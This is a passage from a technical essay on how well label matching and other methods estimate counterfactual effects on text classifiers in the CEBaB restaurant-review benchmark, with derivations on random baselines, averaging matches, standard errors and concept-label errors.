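In the two-class task, matching has by far the lowest L2 (0.19 for BERT, against 0.31 for S-Learner) but a poor cosine score. With two classes, any gain for "positive" is an equal loss for "negative", so cosine distance can only be 0 (right sign) or 2 (wrong sign). A score of 0.75 means that matching got the sign wrong in about 38% of cases, assuming that no effect was exactly zero. This is less serious than it sounds, because in those cases either the measured effect or the estimate must usually have been tiny. When the signs differ, L2 exceeds the norm difference by twice the length of the shorter vector, yet the L2 and norm-difference scores agree to two decimals. For example, a classifier that is 98% sure that a review is positive may become 97% or 99% sure after an edit to the restaurant's noise level, and a matched review can easily give the wrong sign for a change that small.

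*MCCE* (2024) applied the benchmark's error measure to a classifier based on Llama-3, a newer model than those the benchmark was built on. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) rebuilt the matching procedure with its own label classifiers.

### A random review does better on cosine distance

Abraham and colleagues compared the methods with a random explainer, which draws two random probability vectors and subtracts one from the other. Its cosine distance averages 1.00, because each difference is as likely as its opposite. Every method with a cosine distance near 0.6 therefore seems to capture a good deal about the direction of the effects.

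Wu and colleagues added a more demanding control in an appendix to the 2022 version of their paper. They picked a training text at random, regardless of its labels, ran the explained model on it and subtracted the model's output for the query, as with a matched text. They averaged the results over three seeds of the five-class classifiers.

| Model | L2: matched | L2: random | Cosine: matched | Cosine: random | Norm diff.: matched | Norm diff.: random |
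|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The random text has a better cosine score than matching for all four models. For BERT, it scores 0.53, better than every method in the original comparison, including INLP at 0.59. Allowing matches from the human-edited training texts as well as the originals improved matching's cosine score for BERT to 0.56, still worse than the random text's.

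Matching on the labels does help with the size of the effect, reducing the norm difference by 0.05 to 0.12 compared with the random text. It lowers the L2 distance by 0.03 or 0.04 for three models but raises it by 0.02 for the LSTM. If we average the three distances for BERT, as Toker and colleagues do in their own benchmark, matching on all four labels gives 0.62 and the random text gives 0.64.

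### Why unrelated texts point partly the right way

A short calculation, found in neither paper, suggests why a random text does so well. If the model outputs $q$ on the query, $t$ on the edited version and $r$ on a random text, the measured effect is $t-q$ and the estimate is $r-q$. Both contain $-q$, so the estimate can partly resemble the measured effect even if $r$ contains no information about $t$.

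Suppose the model is always certain, so that every output puts a probability of one on a single class. If the three texts fall into three different classes, then

$$(t-q)\cdot(r-q)=t\cdot r-t\cdot q-q\cdot r+q\cdot q=0-0-0+1=1$$

The three outputs form an equilateral triangle with sides of length $\sqrt2$, and the two effects are the sides that meet at the query's corner. The angle between them is 60 degrees, so the cosine distance is $1-\cos 60^\circ = 0.5$. If the unrelated text falls into the same class as the edited one, the distance is zero. If it falls into the query's class, the estimate is zero and has no direction.

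The argument does not need all three outputs to be certain. If the model is certain about the query alone, every text that changes the output at all must take probability away from the query's class. Let $t_j$ and $r_j$ be the probabilities that the edited and unrelated texts receive for each other class $j$, with totals $T$ and $R$. Then

$$(t-q)\cdot(r-q)=\sum_j t_jr_j+TR\;\ge\;TR,\qquad \lVert t-q\rVert\le\sqrt2\,T,\qquad \lVert r-q\rVert\le\sqrt2\,R$$

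and the cosine is at least $\tfrac12$. So for a query that the model is sure about, no text can have a cosine distance above 0.5, whatever it is about. The averages of 0.53 to 0.57 are slightly higher, as one would expect from classifiers that often divide their probability between neighbouring star ratings.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a second network to predict how the explained model's output would change, and also ran it with random weights for comparison. With random weights, the BERT version had a macro-F1 score of 0.08 on the star ratings, so its outputs contained almost no information about the reviews. But the estimate was still the network's output minus $q$, and its cosine distance was 0.52. For the other three models, the distance was between 0.51 and 0.55.

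Methods without the shared term have no such advantage. Wu and colleagues also measured the average effect of setting a concept to its new value on human-edited training pairs, and used it as the estimate for each test review. This estimate uses real causal effects on the model, but it scored 0.69 on cosine for BERT, well behind a random review. S-Learner and CONEXP do not subtract $q$ either, so they are at a disadvantage when their cosine scores are compared with matching's. Abraham and colleagues suggested that INLP and matching might succeed because of their "tight connection to the original model". A less flattering possible explanation, at least for the cosine scores, is that both methods subtract $q$.

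Matching and a random draw both subtract $q$, so this doesn't explain why matching does worse. A likely reason is that matched texts often receive nearly the same output as the query, which leaves a small difference whose direction depends on incidental details of wording. In an invented example, changing the noise label of a glowing review barely affects a three-class model, and the probabilities (negative, neutral, positive) are (0.02, 0.08, 0.90) for the query and (0.03, 0.12, 0.85) for the edited version.

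| Substitute text | Output | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, another glowing review | (0.01, 0.06, 0.93) | 0.10 | 1.99 | 0.03 |
| Random, a complaint | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 1.01 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

The matched review correctly gives almost no change, but its cosine distance is close to the worst possible. The complaint overstates the effect about sixteenfold, yet its direction looks good because it lowers the probability of "positive". Cosine distance gives this review as much weight as one in which the rating falls from five stars to one. Breaking the scores down by the size of the measured effect would show how often this happens.

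Cosine distance also ignores the order of the star ratings, so it doesn't measure whether an estimate is right about the rating going up or down. If an edit lowers a confident prediction from four stars to two, an estimate of a fall to three and an estimate of a rise to five both have a cosine distance of 0.5.

Checking only whether the rating goes up or down would fix that problem but would not remove the shared term. Suppose the query, its edited version and the match were three unrelated reviews with different scores on a single scale. The effect and the estimate would have the same sign whenever the query's score was the highest or lowest of the three, which happens two times in three. An unrelated text would therefore get the sign right in 67% of cases instead of 50%, and its cosine distance in a two-class task would average 0.67. Matching scored between 0.69 and 0.78 in that task. The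 0.67 is only a rough guide because a real query and its edited version are related. Wu and colleagues also ran their control only on the five-class task. But the calculation suggests that comparing matching with random vectors, which score 1.00, makes it look better than it is in the two-class task as well.

### How accurate is an L2 of 0.81?

Matching scored 0.86 on L2 for the five-class LSTM, which is worse than the score of about 0.76 that an estimate of no change would have received. The 0.76 can be worked out from CausaLM's scores for the same model, which were 0.76 on L2, 0.76 on norm difference and 1.00 on cosine distance. By the identity given earlier, L2 and norm difference can be equal only if the estimate points in exactly the right direction or has a length of zero, and a cosine distance of 1.00 rules out the first possibility. CausaLM was therefore estimating almost no change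 for every review, so its L2 score is about the average length of the measured effects.

The same comparison is possible for the LSTM's other two tasks, because CausaLM's estimates were close to zero there too. With three classes, assuming no change scores about 0.53 and matching scores 0.58. With two classes, matching is clearly better, at 0.20 against 0.28. The evidence for BERT is less direct. TCAV's five-class scores of 0.82 on L2 and 0.78 on norm difference imply that its estimates were close to zero and that the average effect has a length of roughly 0.8. If so, matching's score of 0.81 is no better than assuming no change. Wu and colleagues also used the measured average effects as estimates, which scored 0.80, and a network with random weights, which scored 0.81.

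Matched reviews may still be informative. A researcher can never learn which concept mattered from an estimate of no change, and for the LSTM that estimate has a norm difference of 0.76, compared with 0.50 for matching. Drawing a single review at random also raises matching's L2, and averaging over several would reduce this effect. But matching's rank does not show that it is accurate. It came first on some measures partly because several competing methods had no information about which change they were supposed to estimate, and for the five-class BERT and LSTM no method had an L2 far below the score for no change.

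The lower end of the scale is also uncertain, since even a perfect method would not score zero against human edits. Abraham and colleagues collected 176 pairs of edits made from the same review with the same goal. Most of these pairs differ by at most one star in their majority rating, and the differences matter less when the ratings are merged into three or two classes. But people gave these ratings, and a classifier's probabilities could vary more or less. Running the classifier on both edits and scoring one as an estimate for the other would show roughly how low an ICaCE-Error can go. Without that figure, it is unclear how much of matching's 0.81 comes from the matched reviews and how much from the editing.

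In theory, matching should work best for estimating average effects, because the errors for individual reviews cancel in the average when the conditions for valid matching hold. Abraham and colleagues scored only individual effects and say that they did not evaluate estimates of the average. A method with an L2 of 0.81 on single reviews could therefore give either a good or a badly biased estimate of the average effect of food quality on BERT's output.

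## How much error comes from drawing one matched example at random?

Some of the error in a matched estimate comes from drawing one match at random, since some reviews with the right concept labels are harsher than the missing counterfactual and others are milder. This is the easiest part of the error to reduce, because running the model on several matches and averaging the outputs takes little extra computation. How much averaging helps depends on where the rest of the error comes from.

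### Splitting up the squared error

Let $q$ be the model's output for the query text, $t$ its output for the counterfactual (in CEBaB, the human-edited version), and $\bar m$ its average output over $K$ label-matched examples. The measured effect is $t-q$ and the estimate is $\bar m-q$, so $q$ cancels and the error is $\bar m-t$.

Now assume that the $K$ matches are independent draws from the cell, and that they are also independent of the counterfactual text. Over all queries with the same labels, the expected squared error is then

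$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\bar m-t\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_m-\mu_t\rVert^2+\frac{V_m}{K}+V_t$$

$\mu_m$ and $\mu_t$ are the mean outputs for matches and for counterfactuals, and $V_m$ and $V_t$ are their variances (the average squared distance of an output from its mean). The squared difference of means is bias, which more draws do not reduce. $V_m/K$ is the noise from drawing matches at random. $V_t$ appears because two diners whose reviews share all four labels would still have written different counterfactuals, and the labels contain no information about the difference.

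In the invented pool from earlier, the two reviews that match the lobster review have outputs of 0.10 and 0.20, and the edited version has 0.10. A single draw is off by 0 or 0.10, so its expected squared error is 0.005. Half of this is draw noise, because each output is 0.05 from the cell's mean of 0.15. Averaging both reviews removes that half. The other half comes from the gap of 0.05 between the cell's mean and the edited version. This gap is fixed for the lobster review, but it varies in size and sign across the queries in the cell, and $V_t$ is the spread of these gaps.

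The independence assumption is reasonable for random draws because the procedure uses only the query's labels. It could fail slightly if a match and the query describe the same restaurant, which can happen in CEBaB because it has about two original reviews per restaurant. If a match tends to resemble the counterfactual for this or any similar reason, the error for $K=1$ falls by twice the covariance between their outputs. Methods that look for similar texts are designed to produce this covariance.

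### How much can averaging gain?

When the conditions for valid matching hold, the counterfactuals of all queries with given labels have the same distribution as the real reviews in the target cell. The two distributions then have the same mean and the same variance $V$, so the expected squared error is $(1+1/K)V$.

| Matches averaged | Expected squared error | Fall in root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
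| 1 | 2.00 V | – |
| 2 | 1.50 V | 13% |
| 3 | 1.33 V | 18% |
| 5 | 1.20 V | 23% |
| 10 | 1.10 V | 26% |
| No limit | 1.00 V | 29% |

Three matches give more than 60% of the possible gain. This is convenient because cells are small. The pool of Gat and colleagues averages nine reviews per cell, so many cells contain fewer than ten.

The limit of 29% comes from $V_t$, which remains however many matches we average. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) splits the squared error of an estimated individual treatment effect in a similar way. One part is the distance between a person's effect and the average effect among people with the same recorded characteristics, which no estimator can change. The other part is the error in estimating that average. So, in squared error, the best estimate for the group is also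 the best estimate for each member. Similarly, in label matching, labels alone cannot supply a better substitute for $t$ than the mean output of the cell. A single draw is an unbiased but noisy estimate of this mean.

### Could averaging alone explain S-Learner's lead?

In the five-class task, S-Learner's L2 score was 6% to 17% lower than single-draw matching's. Averaging three matches should reduce the root-mean-square error by 18%. By this rough comparison, averaging alone could account for a lead of this size, even if S-Learner is no better at separating the effects of the concepts.

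One problem is that S-Learner replaces the query's output with a prediction, so $q$ doesn't cancel. Even if S-Learner knew the mean output of every cell exactly, its expected squared error would be

$$V_t+V_q-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(t,q)$$

where $V_q$ is the variance of the queries' outputs. If both variances equal $V$ and the correlation between $t$ and $q$ is $\rho$, this comes to $2(1-\rho)V$. With no correlation, a perfect S-Learner is no better than one random match, and with a correlation of 0.5 it equals the average of unlimited matches. Some positive correlation is likely because a query and its edited version often have much of their wording in common.

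The other problem is that Abraham and colleagues average the distances themselves, not their squares, and averaging matches can reduce the squares without reducing the distances. Take a two-class model that is always certain and classifies 70% of a cell's reviews as negative. Measure its output as the probability of "positive", so that $t$ is 0 or 1 and $\bar m$ is 0.3 on average. The distance between them is $\bar m$ when $t=0$ and $1-\bar m$ when $t=1$, and its expected value is

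$$0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$$

This holds for every $K$. The root-mean-square error still falls by up to 29%, but the average distance does not change. S-Learner was not ahead in the two-class task either.

With more classes, averaging does help. If a model is always certain and a cell's reviews are spread evenly over five star ratings, the average L2 distance falls 18%, from 1.13 with one match to about 0.93 with ten, and approaches 0.89 as more matches are added. The even spread is a made-up assumption, but the result is close to the 16% to 19% reductions that Gat and colleagues measured on five models with $K=10$.

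### Averaging makes the estimated effect smaller

Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to five stars for a query and to two stars for its edited version. The cell contains two matches, and the model assigns probability 1 to one star for the first and to three stars for the second.

| Estimate based on | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one-star match | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The three-star match | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0 |
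| The average of both | 1.22 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

Either match alone gives an effect with exactly the right norm, 1.41, because it moves all the probability from five stars to one other rating, but that rating is wrong in both cases. Averaging the two matches splits the probability between one and three stars, which brings the estimate closer to the measured effect but reduces its norm to 1.22. A single draw therefore scores better on norm difference and worse on the other two distances.

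For a given query, the expected squared length of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\bar m-q\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_m-q\rVert^2+\frac{V_m}{K}$$

so averaging takes the same amount, $(1-1/K)V_m$, off the squared length as off the squared error. Whether this makes the size less accurate depends on how long the measured effects are. If a counterfactual were as unrelated to its query as a random match is, single-match estimates would have the right squared length on average, and averaging would make them too short. But an edited review usually resembles its original, so measured effects tend to be shorter than that, and some shortening of the estimates is an improvement. This may be why Gat and colleagues found only a small change in norm difference for BERT, from 0.45 to 0.43, when they went from one match to ten, while L2 fell from 0.81 to 0.68.

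The shortening also matters when ranking concepts by the size of their individual effects. Averaging over every available match gives concepts with large cells shorter estimates than concepts with small ones, so a rarely mentioned concept such as noise may look more influential than it is. Using the same $K$ for every concept removes this difference, although concepts whose cells contain more varied reviews will still have longer estimates.

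### Average effects and reused matches

Random errors that are independent across queries largely cancel when the estimated effects are averaged. Suppose each single-match estimate has a bias of 0.05 and random error with a standard deviation of 0.30. Averaging reduces that standard deviation to 0.03 with 100 queries and 0.01 with 900. The bias stays at 0.05, so it exceeds the random error beyond a few dozen queries.

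However, the errors are independent only if each query has its own match. In a small cell, many queries draw the same few reviews, and if one of those reviews is unusually harsh, every estimate that uses it is wrong in the same direction. Abadie and Imbens (2006), in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, worked out what this does to the variance. For a model with a single number as its output, let $R_j$ be the number of queries that use review $j$ as a match, and let $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ be the variances of outputs among reviews with the same labels as query $i$ and match $j$. With $n$ queries and $K$ matches each, the variance of the average effect, given the labels, is

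$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2+\sum_j\left(\frac{R_j}{K}\right)^2\sigma_j^2\right]$$

Because $R_j$ is squared, ten uses of one review add ten times as much variance as single uses of ten reviews.

Suppose 100 queries have one match each, and outputs within every cell have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the 100 matches are all different, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.028. If there are only ten distinct matches, and each is the match for ten queries, the standard error is 0.066. A researcher who divides the standard deviation of the 100 differences by $\sqrt{100}$ will get about 0.028 in both cases. With only ten distinct matches, an estimated effect of 0.10 would then appear to be 3.5 standard errors from zero, when it is really 1.5.

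The correction by Abadie and Imbens adds a term to the square of the simple standard error:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_j\frac{R_j(R_j-1)}{K^2}\,\hat\sigma_j^2$$

where $\hat\sigma_j^2$ is an estimate of $\sigma_j^2$. The term is zero if no review serves more than one query. In the example it is 0.0036, which raises the squared standard error from 0.0008 to the correct 0.0044.

Forbidding reuse would avoid this problem, but it would leave later queries in a crowded cell with no match, which is worse. Abadie and Imbens allow reuse because it gives every query a larger choice of matches. With reuse, though, adding queries reduces the error only up to a point. If a cell has nine reviews and every query uses all nine, the error in the cell's mean output has a standard deviation of $0.2/\sqrt9=0.067$ whether there are a hundred queries or a million. To reduce it, the researcher needs more reviews in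 the pool. An average over many cells has a smaller error because the errors of different cells partly cancel.

The choice of $K$ matters less for average effects than for individual ones. Abadie and Imbens studied matching on a single continuous characteristic, such as a patient's age, and compared its variance with the minimum that any estimator of this general kind can reach in large samples. The variance is less than 50% above that minimum with one match per unit and less than 10% above it with five.

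None of these standard errors includes bias. Abadie and Imbens show that inexact matches add a bias that can shrink in proportion to $N^{-1/k}$ for $N$ examples and $k$ continuous characteristics. With three or more characteristics, the bias can shrink more slowly than the standard error, so a large study may give a precise but wrong answer. Exact matching on concept labels avoids this bias because labels take only a few values. The bias returns if the researcher fills an empty cell with reviews that match on only three of the four labels.

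### The edited reviews vary too

Part of $V_t$ comes from lasting differences between writers, and part comes from the editing. CEBaB has 176 pairs of separate edits with the same original and goal, which help show how large the second part is. In the 132 pairs where both edits have a majority star rating, the two ratings usually differ by at most one star, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that editing adds some variation without much effect on the final score. That is fair for average effects, in which such differences mostly cancel, but it seems too optimistic for individual effects, at least for the weaker concepts. Changing the noise concept from negative to positive raises the human rating by 0.72 stars on average, so a one-star difference between two edits is larger than the typical effect.

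The double edits can also show how much of a classifier's ICaCE-Error is due to the editing. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the model's outputs for two independent edits of the same review with the same goal, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert t_1-t_2\rVert^2=2V_{\text{edit}}$$

so half the average squared distance between the two outputs estimates the variance from editing. An ideal method would predict the average output over all possible edits, and its root-mean-square error would be $\sqrt{V_{\text{edit}}}$. That is 29% below the root-mean-square distance between two edits, so scoring one edit as an estimate for the other would give too high a figure for the lowest possible error. The classifier would also give a cleaner result than the star ratings, which vary between raters as well as between edits. The classifier always returns the same output for the same text.

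The benchmark by Toker and colleagues has no variance from editing, because their language model generates the texts without randomness. They note that sampling words at random would add noise to the reference effects. But the texts still vary between writers. In their dataset of job applications, the generator can combine 990 personas with 1,235 templates, giving more than 1.2 million possible texts for a single combination of concept values. The counterfactual has the query's persona and template, while a random match will almost always have different ones. Label matching therefore has a substantial $V_t$ even when the reference effects are exact.

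### A placebo check

A researcher without edited texts cannot compute the error of her estimates, but she can measure the noise by matching without changing any label:

1. Take a query that already has the target labels, such as a review with bad food and rude service.
2. Draw a different review at random from the same cell.
3. Run the model on both and subtract.
4. Repeat this for many queries.

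When two reviews have the same concept labels, the true effect is zero and any difference between the model's outputs is noise. These differences should average about zero. Let $V$ be the variance of the output within a cell, meaning among reviews with the same labels. Two independent draws from the cell have an expected squared difference of $2V$, so half the average squared difference estimates $V$. Abadie and Imbens estimate $\hat\sigma_j^2$ for their standard errors in this way, matching treated units with treated units and untreated with untreated. When they compare a unit with the average of $J$ others, they multiply the squared difference by $J/(J+1)$, which is one half for $J=1$.

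Suppose five placebo pairs give differences of +0.10, −0.20, +0.05, −0.05 and +0.10 in the probability of "positive". They average zero, and the average squared difference is 0.013. If counterfactuals vary as much as real reviews do, the root-mean-square error of a single-match estimate is $\sqrt{0.013}$, or about 0.11. An estimated effect of −0.40 for food is then clearly more than random error, but an estimated effect of −0.05 for noise level could easily be random error alone. A real check needs far more than five pairs, and they should come from the same cells as the matches, since a model's outputs may vary more for mixed reviews than for glowing ones.

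The check also helps interpret benchmark scores. When matching is valid, the distance between a match and the true counterfactual has the same distribution as the distance between two reviews from the target cell. The average L2 distance in the placebo pairs is therefore the L2 score that chance alone would produce, without any conversion from squared distances. For the five-class BERT, a placebo distance near 0.8 would mean random differences between reviews could account for nearly all of matching's L2 score of 0.81. A distance of 0.4 would suggest that much of the error has another cause, such as bias or unusual edits.

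A good placebo result is not evidence that the matching is valid. For example, unlabelled complaints about the bill can bias the estimated effect of food. But both reviews in a placebo pair come from the group with more of these complaints, so the difference between them still averages zero.

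## What do wrongly predicted concept labels do to the estimate?

The error calculations so far assumed correct concept labels. In practice, a classifier often has to predict them, and some of its predictions are wrong. The effect of a wrong label on the estimate depends on which text it belongs to and which concept it describes.

| Wrong label | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Query, target concept | The match stays the same, but the researcher misdescribes the change |
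| Query, another concept | The search goes to the wrong cell |
| Pool text, target concept | The match may lack the new value |
| Pool text, another concept | The match may differ from the query in a second concept |

A wrong food label on the query does not change the match, because the search does not use that label. But if the query was already negative about the food, making the food bad has no true effect, and the researcher will report random variation as an effect.

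A wrong label in the pool changes which reviews are in the cell. In the invented pool, review E reads "Bland pasta, but kind staff and a beautiful room." If a classifier labels its service negative, E joins A and B as a possible match for the lobster review. Drawing E gives an estimate of 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15, whereas the measured effect is −0.40.

### How accurate are the classifiers?

Abraham and colleagues trained concept classifiers from the same four kinds of model they set out to explain. Each classifier takes a review followed by the name of an aspect, such as "food", and labels that aspect positive, negative or unknown. Trained on the smaller set of 1,755 texts, the classifiers had test macro-F1 scores of 0.82 (LSTM), 0.87 (BERT and GPT-2) and 0.88 (RoBERTa). Trained on the larger set of 11,728 texts, which includes the edited reviews, they scored between 0.87 and 0.90. Each score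 covers all four aspects together, so a classifier could be considerably worse on one of them.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, with each label counted equally, however rare it is. A label's F1 score combines precision (the share of texts given the label that truly have it) with recall (the share of texts truly having the label that were given it). Macro-F1 can therefore differ from accuracy, the share of all texts labeled correctly. Suppose 45 of 100 reviews praise the food, 45 criticize it and 10 don't mention it. A classifier that gets 43, 43 and 6 of these right, and splits its errors in each group evenly between the two wrong labels, has an accuracy of 92% but a macro-F1 of 0.85.

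Suppose a classifier labels each of four aspects correctly 88% of the time and its errors are independent. All four labels are then right for $0.88^4$, or about 60%, of texts. Matching compares two texts, and all eight labels are right for only $0.88^8$, or about 36%, of pairs. Real errors are probably not independent, since a long or sarcastic review is hard to label on every aspect. If the errors cluster in a few difficult texts, more texts will have no errors. At the same accuracy per aspect, the share of texts with four correct labels could be anywhere from 52% to 88%, depending on how much the errors overlap.

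### Errors in the target concept usually shrink the effect

Let $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ be the model's average outputs for reviews with the old and the new value of the target concept, all with the same other labels. Suppose a share $p$ of the reviews predicted to have the new value truly have it, and the rest have the old value. The estimated average effect is then

$$p\,\mu_{\text{new}}+(1-p)\,\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{old}}=p\,(\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{old}})$$

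so it shrinks by the factor $p$. With $p=0.88$, for example, BERT's food effect of 1.90 stars would fall to 1.67. Averaging over more matches does not help, because each additional match has the same 12% chance of being wrong.

The share $p$ is the classifier's precision for the new value, which can be low for a rare value even if the classifier is very accurate overall. Suppose 5% of reviews praise the noise level, and a classifier detects 90% of them but also labels 2% of the other reviews as praising it. The classifier labels about 98% of reviews correctly, yet $p$ is only 0.70.

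Wrong target labels on the queries shrink the average further. If a share $r$ of the queries truly have the old value and the rest already have the new one, the factor becomes $p+r-1$. If both shares are 0.88, the food effect falls to 1.44 stars. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, credits this result to a 1973 paper by the econometrician Dennis Aigner.

With three possible labels, though, errors do not always shrink the effect. Changing food from negative to unknown raises BERT's rating by 1.00 star. If 12% of the reviews labelled positive actually don't mention the food, the estimate for a change from negative to positive is

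$$0.88\times1.90+0.12\times1.00=1.79$$

which is only 6% too low. But if 12% of the reviews labelled unknown actually praise the food, the estimate for a change from negative to unknown is $0.88\times1.00+0.12\times1.90=1.11$, which is 11% too high.

Shrinkage can also reverse a ranking if it is stronger for one concept than for another. Service changes BERT's output by 1.42 stars and ambiance changes it by 1.27. With $p=0.85$ for service and $p=0.97$ for ambiance, the estimates would be 1.21 and 1.23.

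### Errors in the other concepts let confounding back in

Matching on service is supposed to make reviews of good food and reviews of bad food equally likely to describe bad service. If a classifier predicts the service label, this is no longer true.

Suppose 80% of the reviews with bad food also describe bad service, compared with 20% of those with good food. For simplicity, assume that every review has an opinion of the service and that a classifier gets it right 88% of the time, whatever the food was like. Among reviews with the predicted label "bad service", the share that truly describe bad service is

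$$\frac{0.8\times0.88}{0.8\times0.88+0.2\times0.12}=97\%\ \text{(bad food)},\qquad \frac{0.2\times0.88}{0.2\times0.88+0.8\times0.12}=65\%\ \text{(good food)}$$

The two groups have the same predicted service label but still differ by 32 percentage points in actual service. Without matching, the difference would be 60 points, so matching on the predicted label removes only about half of the confounding. The gap is also 32 points among reviews with the predicted label "good service".

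With BERT's service effect of 1.42 stars, the remaining gap would add about 0.45 stars to the estimated effect of food, assuming the two effects add up. In this example, the bias is larger than the 0.23 stars lost to shrinkage at $p=0.88$ and goes in the opposite direction. A researcher can't count on the two biases cancelling, because they depend on different classifier errors and on how strongly the concepts are correlated.

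### Errors related to the model's output

The calculations above assume that, given the true labels, the classifier's errors are unrelated to the explained model's output. This is doubtful in label matching because both models process the same text. In CEBaB, both also start from the same kinds of pretrained model. If both rely on strong words such as "disgusting", they will tend to fail on the same mild complaints.

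In an invented example, 200 reviews have the same service, ambiance and noise labels. The 100 that praise the food get an average predicted rating of 3.9 stars, and the 100 that criticize it get 2.0, so the true effect of bad food is −1.90. A classifier labels the food correctly in 180 reviews but labels it "positive" in 20 that criticize it. All 80 negative labels are correct ($p=1$), as are 100 of the 120 positive labels ($r=5/6$). The standard correction would therefore divide the estimate by $p+r-1=5/6$.

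| The 20 mislabelled reviews | Estimated effect | After dividing by 5/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Random complaints (average rating 2.0) | −1.58 | −1.90 |
| Mild complaints (average rating 3.0) | −2.00 | −2.40 |
| Harsh complaints (average rating 1.0) | −1.17 | −1.40 |

The classifier is 90% accurate in all three cases, but the estimate can be too small or too large. The correction works only when the labelling errors are random. If the mislabelled reviews are mild complaints, the correction makes the estimate less accurate. In that case, the estimate also hides a weakness of the explained model, because the complaints that the model responds to too weakly are missing from the matches.

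Farahat gives an exact formula for the difference between two labelled groups:

$$\hat\tau=(p+r-1)\,\tau+\kappa_1\Delta_1+\kappa_0\Delta_0$$

Here $\tau$ is the true difference. Among texts that truly have the new value, $\Delta_1$ is the average outcome of those the classifier found minus the average outcome of those it missed. Among texts that truly have the old value, $\Delta_0$ is the average outcome of the mislabelled ones minus the average outcome of the correctly labelled ones. The weights $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_0$ are never negative. When few texts in either group are mislabelled, $\kappa_1$ is close to the share of texts with the new value that the classifier misses. If it misses half of them, about half of any difference between the found and missed texts enters the estimate.

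Farahat found a large bias of this kind in 35,618 LinkedIn job postings. A 7-billion-parameter language model labelled each posting as remote or not, and a regression then estimated how much more the remote jobs paid. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, often because a long posting mentioned remote work only once. Checking only the postings it labelled remote would not have revealed this, because very few of those labels were wrong. The missed jobs paid about 8% more than comparable ones it found. The estimated pay gap was 0.086 on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 0.14 after correction. About two thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed. This is a single dataset, and the outcome was a salary instead of a model's output, but the same thing could easily happen with a food complaint in the middle of a long review.

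Simulations also show that accuracy is a poor guide to bias. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), the true effect is 1.0 and three simulated annotators make different kinds of errors. Random errors give an estimate of 0.62, while errors concentrated in one of the two groups give 0.37 or 1.43. The annotator with random errors comes closest despite scoring worse on overall performance measures. These errors were in the outcome, which label matching observes exactly, but the table above shows that errors in concept labels can also bias an estimate in either direction. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) likewise found that a more accurate text classifier did not always give a more accurate causal estimate.

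### Did human labels improve the CEBaB scores?

Two versions of the matching baseline give some direct evidence. Abraham and colleagues matched on predicted labels. Wu and colleagues matched on the labels of the edited text, apparently human labels. They don't say so explicitly, but in a related experiment they contrast predicted labels with "the true concept label from the dataset." Across four models and three distances, the two versions' scores never differ by more than 0.01.

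L2 could hardly have shown a difference between the two kinds of label, because for BERT even a random text scores only 0.03 worse than a match. Norm difference is more informative because matches score 0.44 and random texts score 0.55. In the earlier illustration, 64% of text pairs had at least one wrong label. If each of those matches were as bad as a random text, predicted labels would give a norm difference of about 0.51. The actual score was 0.44 with both kinds of label. Either the classifiers make fewer errors than the illustration assumes, or a match with one wrong label is still much better than a random text, and probably both are true.

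In that related experiment, Wu and colleagues took a network trained to imitate the explained model and replaced its internal representation of the target concept with one from another review. When they trained the network on human-edited pairs, choosing that review by predicted instead of human labels changed the L2 scores by at most 0.03. This supports the same conclusion, although the experiment used only the target concept's label.

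The comparison is less reassuring about average effects, because averaging over queries would not remove a bias that barely changes the scores of individual estimates. Random variation dominates the error of those estimates. For example, adding a bias of 0.1 to a root-mean-square error of 0.80 raises it only to 0.81.

The human labels also have gaps. Abraham and colleagues report food labels for 14,065 of the 15,089 texts and noise labels for only 9,541. In the sample record they published with the dataset, the food and ambiance labels are blank. Some matches made with human labels may therefore have used fewer than four labels.

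### Correcting for label errors

For a single query, the simplest remedy is for a researcher to read the query and its matches, label the query herself, and discard any match that lacks the required labels. This corrects wrong labels on the texts she reads, but it doesn't recover suitable reviews that the classifier left out of the cell. If those are mostly mild complaints, the remaining matches will still be too harsh.

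One option for average effects is to correct the estimate with known error rates, in the simplest case by dividing it by $p+r-1$. In *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018) tested a more general version on simulated texts and Yelp reviews. In the Yelp experiment, they estimated how a favourable star rating affects whether users mark a review as useful. They hid the ratings, predicted them from the text, and corrected the estimate with error rates from a smaller sample that had the true ratings. They estimated these rates separately for each value of the outcome and the confounder, so the correction allowed for errors related to the outcome.

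The corrected estimates varied widely. On the simulated texts, where the classifier was nearly perfect, the uncorrected estimates were clearly better. Wood-Doughty and colleagues attribute the instability to dividing by small probabilities estimated from little data. The food effect shows how this can happen. With $p=r=0.6$, the estimate is 0.38 stars, and dividing by 0.2 correctly restores 1.90. But if the researcher estimates both shares as 0.55, she divides by 0.1 and gets 3.80, and if she estimates them as 0.65, she divides by 0.3 and gets 1.27.

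The error rates must also be measured on texts representative of those being studied. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows this for content moderation. Known error rates allow an exact correction to the estimated prevalence of violations, but if the rates come from a convenience sample, the corrected estimate can be wrong when more widely seen content is also harder to label.

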